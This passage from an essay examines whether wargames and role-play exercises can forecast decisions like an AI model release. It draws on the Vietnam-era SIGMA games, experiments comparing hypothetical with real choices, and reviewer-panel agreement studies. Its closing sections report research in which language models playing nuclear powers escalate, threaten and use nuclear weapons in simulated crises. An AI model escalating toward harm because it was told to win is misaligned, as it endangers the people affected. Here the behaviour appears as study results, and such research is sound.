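Armstrong makes nearly the same argument for role-play, that people cannot reliably imagine the other side's moves. But Schelling would study a surprising move, while Armstrong would run the game again to see how often it recurred. Levine's objections seem right about any single game, but they are weaker against repeated games whose results somebody checks. Schelling's defence doesn't cover a panel that reads a dossier and votes, because the panel has only one centre of decision and so would not produce the misunderstandings he valued most.

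### The Vietnam games

Between 1962 and 1967, the Pentagon ran a series of games called SIGMA about the growing war in Vietnam. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) relates to a game held from 6 to 9 April 1964. The game had three teams of about 15 players, two moves, and umpires who were free to decide the results. The organisers wanted to test strategies the United States was already considering.

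Harold Ford, who worked on Vietnam for the CIA at the time, describes the game in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. Blue bombed North Vietnam, which took heavy punishment but kept increasing its pressure on the South. Blue then had to either expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, attended the critique on the last day and furiously claimed that somebody had rigged the game.

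*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that Blue tried bombing throughout the series and that it never worked. The United States began sustained bombing in early 1965 and eventually lost the war. The games therefore seem to have predicted both that the government would bomb and that bombing would fail. These are separate predictions, and the evidence for each has problems.

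The prediction that bombing would fail came largely from the umpires. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, explains in an interview with the institution that the control team decided how well the bombing worked and how the public reacted. LeMay was wrong about Vietnam, but it was fair to question a result that the umpires had largely decided. The umpires were right, but a group of intelligence officers reached a similar conclusion without a game. Ford reports that in March 1964 this group, under Robert Johnson of the State Department, concluded that bombing would neither bring North Vietnam to the negotiating table nor make it relax its pressure. Intelligence officers also sat on the game's teams, so the game may mostly have reflected what they already believed.

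The prediction of adoption is weaker evidence for role-play than it first appears. Ford writes that America's later use of air power "somewhat resembled" Blue's course. But three weeks before the game, President Johnson had ordered planners to prepare for "graduated overt military pressure" against the North, and the Blue team included firm believers in air power. Anyone who had read the order could have made the same forecast. The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting the dates on which the bombing began and Marines landed at Da Nang. This is less impressive if the dates came from the scenario writers rather than the players, or if the games also contained many dates that proved wrong.

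SIGMA also shows how a forecaster can misread an after-action report. Someone who read that bombing would fail, and assumed that the government would listen, would have wrongly predicted no bombing, when what Blue had done in the game pointed to the right answer. The games did persuade some officials, including George Ball, the under-secretary of state, who asked why the government was contemplating air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. But LeMay, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the defence secretary Robert McNamara dismissed the games, and Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results reached the president. Similarly, an AI company may still release a model after an exercise in which attackers defeat its safeguards.

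### Errors in the rules

Many other games rested on assumptions that turned out to be wrong. The US Navy did not realise until 1943 that Japan had a torpedo with about the range of a cruiser's guns, so the Naval War College could not have included it in the rules of its earlier games. The torpedo was also a surprise, although Admiral Nimitz named the kamikaze attacks as the only one of the war with Japan.

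Designers also disagreed about weapons they knew. In declassified rules from 1976 to 1984, the chance of success for what appears to be the same tank shot ranges from 6% to 96%. Well-known Cold War games also left out a basic weakness in the Soviet army. Until the mid-1970s, its divisions had so few supply trucks that they might have run out of supplies three days into an attack on Western Europe.

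Even after the event, it can be hard to say whether a game was wrong. A board game published in 2003 had Russia send perhaps 150,000 troops into Ukraine and NATO respond with an equal force. When fighting began in 2014, it mostly involved small units, so the game looked badly mistaken. In 2022, Russia invaded with at least that many troops, although NATO still sent none to fight.

Errors like these damage forecasts of how a war will go more than forecasts of what leaders will decide, because leaders act on what they believe. If a company's staff wrongly think that hackers will rarely get past a safeguard, an organiser who wants to predict the company's decision should put that mistake in the dossier, but one who wants to predict whether the release will end badly needs to know how often hackers will actually succeed. The wargamers' warnings are mostly about forecasting outcomes, while Armstrong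 and Green try to forecast only decisions.

### When a warning changes the decision

Reflexivity is a forecast's effect on the event it predicts, as with Grierson's warning about shipping. If players choose full release in an exercise and it ends badly, the company may limit the real release as a result. The players' choice would then be a wrong forecast of the company's decision, even though the exercise served its purpose.

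Wargamers often care more about exploring decisions than about predicting them. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) calls a game useful if people act on its information in a way that observably affects national security, or if the participants gain something from it. Its working definition of a valid game requires that the objectives suit gaming and drive the design, the players follow that design, the report is honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts the game as valid. The paper calls these conditions necessary but insufficient, and none of them requires the players' choices to match later events.

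Because an exercise can influence the decision it forecasts, an organiser can always excuse a failed forecast by saying that the warning worked. To support this, the organiser would need to show what the company had planned before the exercise, who read the results and what changed because of them. This influence can also make an exercise look more accurate than it was, because a company that has rehearsed a limited release and has a list of vetted users ready may be more likely to choose that kind of release.

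Exercises that decision-makers ignore are therefore easier to check. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese fleet's staff played through their plan, and somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed theirs during the raid on the island. Rubel reports that the planners did not even order more searches in the direction an ambush would come from. The Americans then carried out such an ambush. The question was a good warning, but not an estimate of how likely an ambush was.

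### Why the disclaimer is hard to keep

Wargamers find it hard to avoid describing games as predictions. The Hoover Institution says in PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) that wargames "do not predict what will happen in conflict or crisis". But Schneider, in her interview with Hoover, calls the SIGMA games "games that predicted the future". Kempster (1985) did the same in a press article, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. Levine had expected readers to treat games this way. If readers will use the results as forecasts whatever the organisers say, someone ought to find out how accurate those forecasts are.

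Careers and budgets also depend on the results. PolicyEd notes that organisations have changed rules to influence outcomes and leaked results that helped their cause. Downes-Martin and colleagues list three conditions present in nearly all scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce their experiments precisely. They find all three in wargaming and advise against letting the sponsor play Blue (its own side) or judge the results. This advice complicates forecasting a release decision, because the company's leaders might otherwise be the obvious players.

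Games can show why people make real decisions only if players act as they would in real life, and PolicyEd wants games to be believable enough for this. But if an organiser achieves it, the players' choices are also evidence of what similar people would do in a similar situation. This is a deeper problem with saying that games show why people choose but not what they will choose.

A claim about a cause predicts the direction of an effect, and researchers can check that prediction. A wargamer could fairly answer that causes are often easier to know than outcomes. For example, doctors know that smoking causes lung cancer but cannot say which smokers will get it.

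Averch and Lavin made this kind of check in 1964. In their games, Red tended to answer each American move with a matching one. They compared this with the Cuban missile crisis, in which the Soviet Union could have responded to American pressure by putting pressure on Berlin but did not. They concluded that matching moves were more common in their games than in history, and suspected that poor communication between the teams had contributed to the escalation. A researcher could test that by letting half the teams talk in private.

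Some wargamers now design games to be repeated. Niblack and Kanter designed the game in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (1990) so that they could change key variables and run it again. Schneider ran one series about cyberattacks and nuclear command for three years, with 580 players in about 115 teams, and published the data so that others could repeat the work. She was looking for patterns that hold beyond any one game. A pattern that also held outside games would be a basis for forecasting, even if wargamers prefer not to use that term.

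The two views differ on whether players choose as the real decision-makers would, which depends on the stakes, the players and the institutions. On stakes, Rubel finds that players tend to be more aggressive than real commanders, because no lives are at risk and the game ends before they have to live with the results. In Cold War games, Blue players often lost groups of amphibious ships because they had left them exposed.

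Players who don't hold a job may not decide as someone who does would. Averch and Lavin thought that their players lacked the knowledge and experience that government officials have, especially foreign officials, whereas Green's students did well with a short role description. A few people in a room may also be unable to reproduce the decision of a whole organisation. Averch and Lavin point out that officials sometimes resist or divert even a president's orders. A panel's decision is final once the members have voted, but a company's leaders may still have to get theirs past the board, the engineers and the people who promised the model to customers.

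## Whether choices without real consequences match choices with them

The lack of real stakes in a tabletop exercise could distort a forecast in either direction. Players may be too cautious because holding a model back loses them nothing, while a real chief executive might lose customers, a bonus or the job. They may also be too willing to release a model because they lose nothing if criminals then misuse it. Rubel thinks that imaginary losses make wargamers too aggressive. Psychologists have studied the effect of stakes in simpler settings by offering people much the same choice hypothetically and for real.

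### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and introduced them to another volunteer, who was about to receive a series of painful electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken the next shock, and a full pound cancelled it. Participants watched the shocks on video. At the end, they could multiply their remaining money by a random number from one to ten, so protecting the volunteer could cost them up to £200. The volunteer was secretly working with the researchers, and the videos were old recordings. The researchers excluded four people who seriously doubted the set-up.

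These participants kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said they would keep £1.53 on average. Only 7% of them said they would keep anything. The researchers asked 88 other people to predict the difference, and 74% wrongly expected people to keep less when the choice was real.

A release decision poses a similar conflict because the company gains from the launch while strangers bear much of the risk. If the same pattern held, a panel answering a questionnaire about a dangerous model would be far more cautious than the company. Economists call a related problem hypothetical bias. People asked what they would pay for a public good, such as a cleaner river, tend to name more than they pay when the payment is real.

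The gap in the Cambridge experiment may be partly due to the choices on offer. The written version asked people whether they would keep the £20 or spend it to stop all the shocks. They kept £1.53 on average, almost exactly what would result if two of the 26 kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing. People in the real version could compromise 20 times, for example by paying 40p to make a shock milder. A company can compromise too, by releasing a model to vetted users or adding safeguards. If an exercise offers only "release" and "withhold", participants might give a more high-minded answer than they would with the full range of options, even if nothing else changed.

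### Harming one to spare several

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested a version with mice in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Students in the laboratory saw a shock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. After 20 seconds, the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button, whereas 34% of the 83 who only read about it said they would not.

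The machine delivered no shocks, and many students suspected this. On average they were 55% sure that the mice were safe, so they only partly believed that their choice had real consequences. But leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results, and most students felt very uncomfortable.

In both experiments, people were more likely to follow a simple moral rule, such as "do not cause harm", when they only imagined the choice. In the one with mice, people facing the real choice were more willing to cause a small harm to prevent a larger one, even though they gained nothing from it. Releasing an AI model that finds software flaws would make money and help defenders, but it would also help some attackers. A panel that only reads about the model may give too little weight to both the money and the benefit to defenders, and either error would make it too reluctant to release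 the model.

Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether people's answers to ten imaginary dilemmas predicted what they did with the mice, and found no significant link. After critics re-analysed the data, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study was too small to show whether such answers predict real choices any worse than they predict imaginary ones.

Later work found some connection between hypothetical and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn's team gave 794 people a similar choice involving real shocks to human volunteers, and concluded that answers to imaginary dilemmas "moderately predict" behaviour. Bostyn calls the link "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) found 301 people who had answered trolley problems online four or five years earlier and had them decide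 which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. Their old answers helped predict their choices. But their own bonuses were not at risk, so unlike the Cambridge participants, they did not have to choose between their own gain and someone else's loss.

These links are between what a person says and what the same person does, so they would help an organiser who could recruit the company's actual leaders. When students or officials stand in for the leaders, it matters more whether the group's choices are skewed overall, as the 34% and 16% suggest they might be.

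Bostyn's experiment with human volunteers also showed that a decision can depend on the one before it. After watching the shocks, each participant faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share out the pain, and Bostyn writes that the first choice did not predict the second. Players in an AI exercise usually have no earlier decision to react to. The leaders of a company that has just delayed one model and lost customers to a rival may treat the next model differently, even if the test results are the same.

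An exercise could even get the direction of an effect wrong. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* describes a trolley-style dilemma staged as a small game show. When the researchers actually ran the show, more people thought that a player should press the button than thought that an audience member should. When people only imagined such a show, the difference was reversed. The study measured opinions about what somebody should do rather than decisions, but the reversal suggests that exercises may not reliably show even which factors make release more likely.

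### What nurses said and what nurses did

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a test of 22 nurses on night duty who did not know they were being studied. A researcher telephoned them, claimed to be a doctor they had never met, and ordered 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug for a patient. The label gave a daily maximum of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses, about 95%, went to give the drug before a hidden observer stopped them. When Charles Hofling's team described the same situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, 31 of them, or 94%, said they would refuse.

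People who answer questionnaires probably flatter themselves, but they are also more likely to notice the problem. About half of the nurses who obeyed had not noticed the overdose. Someone who reads a description of the case can hardly miss it, because the description is written to present the problem. A dossier for a review panel has the same defect. It may put the most alarming test result on the first page, while the company's leaders receive that result in an appendix to a long report during a busy launch week. The panel would then be more cautious than the leaders simply because it had noticed more.

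The size of the gap also depends heavily on the situation. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital, and the nurses could consult their colleagues. Only two prepared to give it. The questionnaire would have predicted these nurses' behavior well. Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Still, leaders who understand the test results and can discuss them with a colleague may behave much more like the Valium nurses than like Hofling's.

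### Whether acting a role closes the gap

A tabletop exercise falls somewhere between a questionnaire and a real decision. The players face no real consequences, but they have to meet, argue with colleagues and settle on a choice. So it matters whether questionnaire answers differ from real decisions because nothing is at stake or because the people answering aren't in the situation they're asked about.

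FeldmanHall and colleagues tested this with three more imaginary versions of their experiment. One group read a longer description, and another worked through the 20 rounds on a computer. A third group of 15 people went through nearly the whole procedure, including meeting the volunteer and feeling a sample shock, but with imaginary money and shocks. People kept more money the closer their version was to the real situation, and the third group kept about as much as the people with real money. With groups of 15 and 20, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Even so, this is probably the most encouraging result for forecasting decisions with role-play, because a detailed rehearsal removed the error without real stakes.

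The result may not fully apply to a release decision. The Cambridge participants made choices as themselves, and most people have a good idea of what £20 is worth to them. Someone who plays a chief executive has to imagine another person's job and sums of money that few players have ever been responsible for.

Mixon's role-played version of Milgram's obedience experiment also came much closer to the original result than psychology students' predictions did. But Milgram ran 23 versions with different scripts and actors, and obedience ranged from 0% to 92.5% (Social Science Space, 2014). The famous 65% comes from a single version with 40 people. A role-play based on that version would have been a poor forecast of most of the others. The match would be more impressive if role-players also stopped obeying in the versions where Milgram's participants did.

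In his 1977 article on Panalba, Armstrong reviewed 13 comparisons between role-play and other methods, mostly laboratory experiments, and found substantial differences in only two. He was defending role-play, and some of the agreement was partial. In two of the studies, people who pretended to expect an electric shock answered a questionnaire much as people who really expected one did, but their physical reactions differed. Players may therefore give realistic answers without feeling the fear that would influence a harder choice.

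Armstrong's review also includes a study of a national leader's decision. Crow and Noel had people play the leader of Mexico in a disguised version of the events before the United States annexed Texas, and choose a response on a scale from 1 (peaceful) to 11 (warlike). Historians thought that 1 or 2 would have been best, and put the real decision at about 4 or 5, which 57% of the players also chose. Only 1% chose the better course. Most players made the same mistake as Mexico's leader even though, unlike him, they had nothing to lose. This is only one case, but it concerns the kind of decision an organiser wants to forecast.

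Medical simulations show that people defer to authority even when no patient is in danger. Simply Psychology describes a simulated emergency run by Delaloye and colleagues (2020), in which an actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong drug treatment. Half of the 48 pediatric resuscitation teams followed the order. In a similar study in 2022, 21 of 59 students did not directly challenge a senior doctor who kept failing to insert a breathing tube into a dummy. Hardly any of Hofling's questionnaire respondents had expected to defer to a doctor in this way.

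Researchers have tested the effect of stakes directly by telling some mock jurors that their verdict would count, but the results are mixed.

Acting out a decision seems to remove much of the difference between choices with and without real consequences when the pressure comes from the task or from people in the room, such as a senior colleague who wants an answer. The evidence is much weaker for pressures that come from outside the room and last for months, and AI companies' leaders face many of these.

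### How role-play could bias a release decision

Players may want to look responsible, which would push them towards delaying or withholding a model. In Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018), a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, Bostyn suggests that people facing an imaginary choice can pick the most socially acceptable option because they do not have to live with it. Warning players about this bias is unlikely to help much. In a 2025 study by Mazzocco and colleagues, also described by Simply Psychology, 414 adults predicted how they would behave in Milgram's experiment. Telling half of them beforehand that 65% of the original participants had obeyed to the end did not significantly change their predictions. Giving players a role and having them meet appears to work better, since the Panalba boards behaved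 so differently from the people who filled in Armstrong's questionnaire. The bias is probably strongest when safety researchers play in front of other safety researchers and everyone knows how everyone voted.

Players may also try to give the organiser the result the organiser wants. Armstrong cites a review that found little evidence of this in psychology experiments, and a role-play in which two experimenters with opposite expectations got the same results. Pressure can even backfire. According to The Psychologist, when Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment, prompts worked less well the more they sounded like orders, and everyone who was told they had no choice refused to go on. But only people who had already resisted gentler prompts were told this, so they were unusually stubborn. However, participants in such experiments often cannot tell what the researcher hopes to find,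 whereas a player invited by an AI safety organisation can probably guess. That would bias the exercise towards caution, or towards release if a company ran it to rehearse its own launch.

A player who has never run a company may act like the chief executives in the news. Players who think technology executives are reckless would then lean towards release, while someone playing a government official would lean towards restriction if they think regulators are stern. There is little evidence for this. Some of Armstrong's Panalba players said they had only followed their role, but Armstrong doubted this excuse because many of them were reluctant to follow the role that made them responsible to customers and employees. Role-players in the Milgram case obeyed more often than the original participants, perhaps because they were exaggerating their roles or perhaps by chance. Armstrong's instruction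 to players to act as themselves should reduce the problem, but it also makes the forecast depend on what the players are like.

Players and organisers may also prefer a bold launch or a public refusal to a two-week delay for more tests, which is sensible but dull to play. This bias would make both extremes too common in exercises and delay too rare. The evidence for it comes from wargames rather than controlled experiments, and concerns organisers at least as much as players. In the third of RAND's European games, for example, the Control team changed a country's behaviour to keep the game going.

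Exercises also compress time, which can remove the small steps by which people commit themselves. Milgram's participants began with a mild shock and raised it a little at a time. According to Medical Xpress (2008), 82.5% of them continued after the learner first cried out in pain at 150 volts, and 79% of those went all the way to 450. A company also commits to a launch in steps, such as reserving computing power, briefing customers and announcing a date. By the time a worrying test result arrives, stopping means undoing months of work. A panel that meets for an afternoon has made none of these commitments, so it can probably stop more easily.

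Finally, players have no career or share price at risk. FeldmanHall and colleagues explain their results by saying that moral rules keep much of their force in imagination, while imaginary money loses it. On that account, players in an AI exercise will be too cautious. Rubel's wargamers, with no lives at risk, were too aggressive. Both findings make sense if players give too much weight to whatever the exercise makes vivid and too little to whatever it leaves abstract. Wargame commanders have an enemy to beat, and the sailors who would die are only counters on a board. People who read FeldmanHall's short description were thinking about a person in pain, and the money was only a number. The direction of the error in an AI exercise may therefore depend on the materials. Players given six pages on cyberattacks and one line about revenue would lean towards withholding the model, while players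 given a chief executive's brief about investors, rivals and launch dates, with only an estimate of the number of victims, would lean towards release.

### What an exercise can reproduce

Organisers can reproduce group pressure fairly well, since it needs only a group and some differences in rank, and they can reproduce a deadline with a clock. They can also assign a duty in the role brief, but this may not be enough by itself. Armstrong found that the stakeholder resolution significantly changed the Panalba boards' decisions only when combined with the figures for losses to customers and employees.

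Organisers can narrow some other gaps fairly easily, without real stakes. They can bury the alarming test result in a long report, as a company might, and see whether anybody finds it. They can also start the exercise several decisions earlier, so that the players choose a launch date and promise the model to customers before learning what the tests found. One of those earlier decisions could be a delay that lost the company business, which would give the players a little of the history that mattered so much to Bostyn's participants. FeldmanHall's third group suggests that such changes could make a large difference.

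Players in a tabletop exercise have no reason to fear for their jobs. They won't have to face colleagues who spent a year on a model that will not ship, or read about the victims in the newspaper. An organiser could give players something to lose by paying them according to how well the imaginary company does and deducting money for imaginary harm. However, the organiser would first have to decide how much revenue is worth how much harm, and the players would respond to that decision. How a real company's leaders make this trade-off is a large part of what the organiser is trying to learn.

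## Whether it matters who sits on the panel

An AI company's leaders are the obvious people to play themselves, but few organisers could get them for one afternoon, let alone for the ten or so sessions that Armstrong recommends. Organisers usually use students, officials and subject experts instead, and researchers have recently tried language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. To choose among these, an organiser first needs to know how closely two panels of the same kind agree. If a panel's decision depends on which ten people turned up, a single session is a poor forecast, however well qualified those people are.

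### When two committees judge the same work

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. In 2014, its chairs sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the committees, who disagreed about 203 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

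In 2021, the two committees agreed on 77% of papers. Because committees reject most papers, two that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have agreed on about 65%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it only about half the time. They agreed even less about the best papers. One committee picked 29 for special attention at the conference, the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

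Panels reviewing an AI model would have the same difficulty with any option they seldom choose. For example, if few panels vote to withhold a model, one such vote is weak evidence that a second panel would do the same, and probably weaker evidence of what the company would do.

The conference's reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, which is perhaps the closest they came to judging whether something was safe to release. Among the duplicated papers, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Beygelzimer and colleagues think this happened because reviewers were unsure what to flag. Panels with a written capability threshold should agree more often, although people would still have to decide whether mixed test results meet a threshold for hacking skill.

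Some of the disagreement was about papers that could reasonably have gone either way. If borderline verdicts count as agreement, the committees disagreed about only 16% of papers in 2021. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two committees reached opposite decisions. So even if all ten members of a panel vote the same way, the organiser can't assume that another ten would have agreed.

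Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, tested whether discussion brings panels closer together. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that funds medical research. The reviewers sat on four mock panels, which drew on the same pool of 25 grant applications, and scored applications before and after discussing them. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Discussion raised alpha from 0.09 to 0.67 within panels, but alpha between panels fell from 0.23 to -0.05.

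Members of the same panel came to agree with one another, but different panels did not. Three panels discussed an application the researchers called Abel. Its assigned reviewers started with averages equivalent to 20, 27 and 33 on a scale from 10 (best) to 90 (worst). After discussion, the panels gave it 20, 29 and 50.

In one panel's transcript, three reviewers each gave an application a 4. The chair remarked that the panel had raised "pretty serious concerns" for such a good score, and all three changed it to a 5, which is a worse score. A different chair might have let the scores stand. The chair of a safety panel could shift its decision just as easily by asking whether everyone is really comfortable with a release.

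Only 12 applications came before more than one panel, so the increase in disagreement between panels may be partly due to chance. But there is no sign that discussion brought the panels closer. In a later article from the same project, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) concluded that an application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

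Some review processes are more consistent than this. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, a study of a large European research programme, found very high agreement among reviewers, both before and after the meetings at which they settled on a score. The study suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. Agreement also depends on how difficult the decision is. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund weak applications more than 80% of the time, but only about a third of the time on the top-scoring ones. Release panels might likewise agree about an obviously harmless model, where the company's decision can be forecast without an exercise, and split over one close to a threshold.

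### How disagreement limits a forecast

If two panels often disagree with each other, one panel cannot reliably predict what the company will decide. Suppose that, given the dossier on the model that finds software flaws, 60% of all possible panels would choose limited release and 10% would choose each of the other four options. Two panels would both choose limited release 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and would agree on another option 4% of the time (4 × 0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 40% of the time in total. A single panel would have a 60% chance of predicting the company's decision if the company chose limited release, and a 10% chance if it chose any other option.

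More generally, as long as the company and the panel have nothing in common except the facts of the case,

hit rate of a single panel ≤ √(rate at which two panels agree).

How often panels agree with each other limits how often they can match the company's decision. If a share p of panels choose the most popular option, at most p of them can match the company, and two panels will agree at least p² of the time. The share that match therefore can't exceed the square root of the agreement rate, which is 63% if panels agree 40% of the time and 50% if they agree 25% of the time. These are best cases, which assume that the company always chooses the panels' most popular option.

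Running more panels overcomes this limit. With ten panels in the example above, limited release would be the single most common result more than nine times out of ten, so an organiser who forecast the most common result would nearly always give the same answer. This is the best argument for Armstrong's advice to hold several sessions, and against forecasting from only one.

However, adding more panels cannot correct an error that they all share. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. The Panalba boards agreed more than most panels do. 79% of the control boards fought the ban, so two picked at random would have made the same choice about 65% of the time. But much of that agreement came from their shared briefs, and it would have been just as strong if the briefs had been wrong about Upjohn.

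Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with the citations papers received over the next seven years. Among the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, scores had practically no correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers, lower scores tended to go with fewer citations. Citations are a crude measure of a paper's worth, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, the reviewers were some of the best-informed people in the field, and their scores barely helped predict which accepted papers their colleagues would cite.

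### Whether expertise helps

In grant review, panels of experts hardly agree more than other panels, which suggests that lack of knowledge isn't the main reason reviewers disagree. The study of reviewer expertise found about the same agreement in pairs with more expertise as in pairs with less. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They examined many possible influences on agreement, including reviewers' experience and expertise, and found that most had small effects. Reviewers probably disagree more about how much weight to give the facts of an application than about the facts themselves, and more expertise doesn't resolve that disagreement.

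Green found that experts forecast conflicts only slightly better than novices did, which also suggests that expertise matters little. But he was comparing their opinions, and an expert might still play a role better than a student. His results do show that role-play can work without experienced players, because his successful role-players were students.

A player's field of expertise also matters. Someone who has spent 20 years defending networks can judge how dangerous the model's hacking skills are, but may not know how an AI company's board reacts when the head of product asks for two more weeks. A former product manager from a rival company might know very little about hacking and still forecast the decision better. Most research on expertise is about knowledge of the subject, but a forecaster needs players who understand how these decisions get made.

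Insiders played in the Contact Energy exercise and the SIGMA games, and both exercises seem to have forecast decisions correctly. But neither shows that insiders play better than outsiders, because nobody gave the same role briefs to a group of students.

Chief executives who play themselves may also misjudge what they would do, as Armstrong's Panalba players did. Acting the decision out should help, but in front of outsiders they may protect their reputations by making the choices they would like regulators to see. Former executives have less reason to do this and know nearly as much, so they are probably the best players an organiser can realistically hope for. This is a judgement based on the reasons above, and an experiment that gave executives and students the same case could easily overturn it.

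### Language models against human experts

Using language models as players would solve the organiser's practical problems, because they are cheap, always available, and can repeat the same exercise a thousand times. But they may not play as people would.

The most direct comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers divided 214 people with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence and academic research into 48 teams to advise an American president on a crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they planned a response after the weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. Each team could choose among 21 actions over the two moves. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams with the same instructions and similar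 backgrounds, running 80 games for each version of the set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did. The newer GPT-4 matched the teams on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. A match only means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could have missed some real ones. The models were more cautious than the teams in some choices and less cautious in others. In the first move, all three more often chose to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often let the AI weapon choose targets.

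The models did better at showing which factors mattered. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's attitude after the misfire. The human teams, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each changed their actions only in response to China's attitude. GPT-3.5, which had matched the human teams on the most actions, also reacted to the crew's training. This is weak evidence because it covers only three factors, but it suggests that an organiser could use models to look for influential details in a dossier before inviting any people.

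Models were much worse at playing different people. Their decisions did not change significantly when the researchers told them that every player was a pacifist, or that every player was an aggressive sociopath. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the discussions that the models wrote for the simulated players. This would be a serious flaw in a release exercise where a model plays both the head of security and the head of product, because the exercise is meant to reproduce the argument between them.

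These three models are now well out of date. Newer, better ones may follow a role more faithfully, but they don't necessarily vary as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews studies in which more capable models played more predictably. The models settled on one strategy, often the self-interested one from game theory, where people would have spread out over several. This matters if an organiser wants to estimate probabilities from the spread of outcomes. If 95 out of 100 runs of one model end in limited release, the organiser may have learned a lot about that model's tendencies and little about the company, because the 100 runs are much closer to one player's opinion than to 100 players' opinions.

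Using several different models helps only a little. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared recent models with human players in a simplified race to develop AI, where players could choose safe or unsafe moves. The models had no common strategy. The model and the personality the researchers had given it could affect whether a player's position in the race was associated with unsafe play. An organiser who simulated a release decision with models from two companies might therefore get different forecasts and not know which to believe.

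### Why models escalate

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to give way or withdraw, and threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions.

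The results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. Claude won all its games against the other models without a deadline, but only a third with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. There were only 21 games, but the differences were large, and a release exercise nearly always has a deadline. An organiser who used models as panellists and tried only one launch date could mistake an effect of that date for a forecast of the company's decision.

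Payne had no human players, so his games cannot show whether people would have escalated as often. He says such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie go further in an essay for War on the Rocks (2026), arguing that games between models offer little insight into a nuclear conflict that humans control. They suspect that models escalate because their training data includes much more writing about threats and nuclear strategy than about how crises calm down.

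*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests another explanation, that the objective matters more than the model. In League and Dawson's game, AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players found a way out of the crisis, and did so again when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, it used nuclear weapons. They contrast their results with Payne's games, 95% of which included tactical nuclear strikes. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a menu, so they cannot be sure which difference mattered.

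If they are right, a model's role brief matters even more than a human's, because people also bring their own habits and scruples to the exercise. Telling a model that its goal is to win the market may be close to telling it to release the capability.

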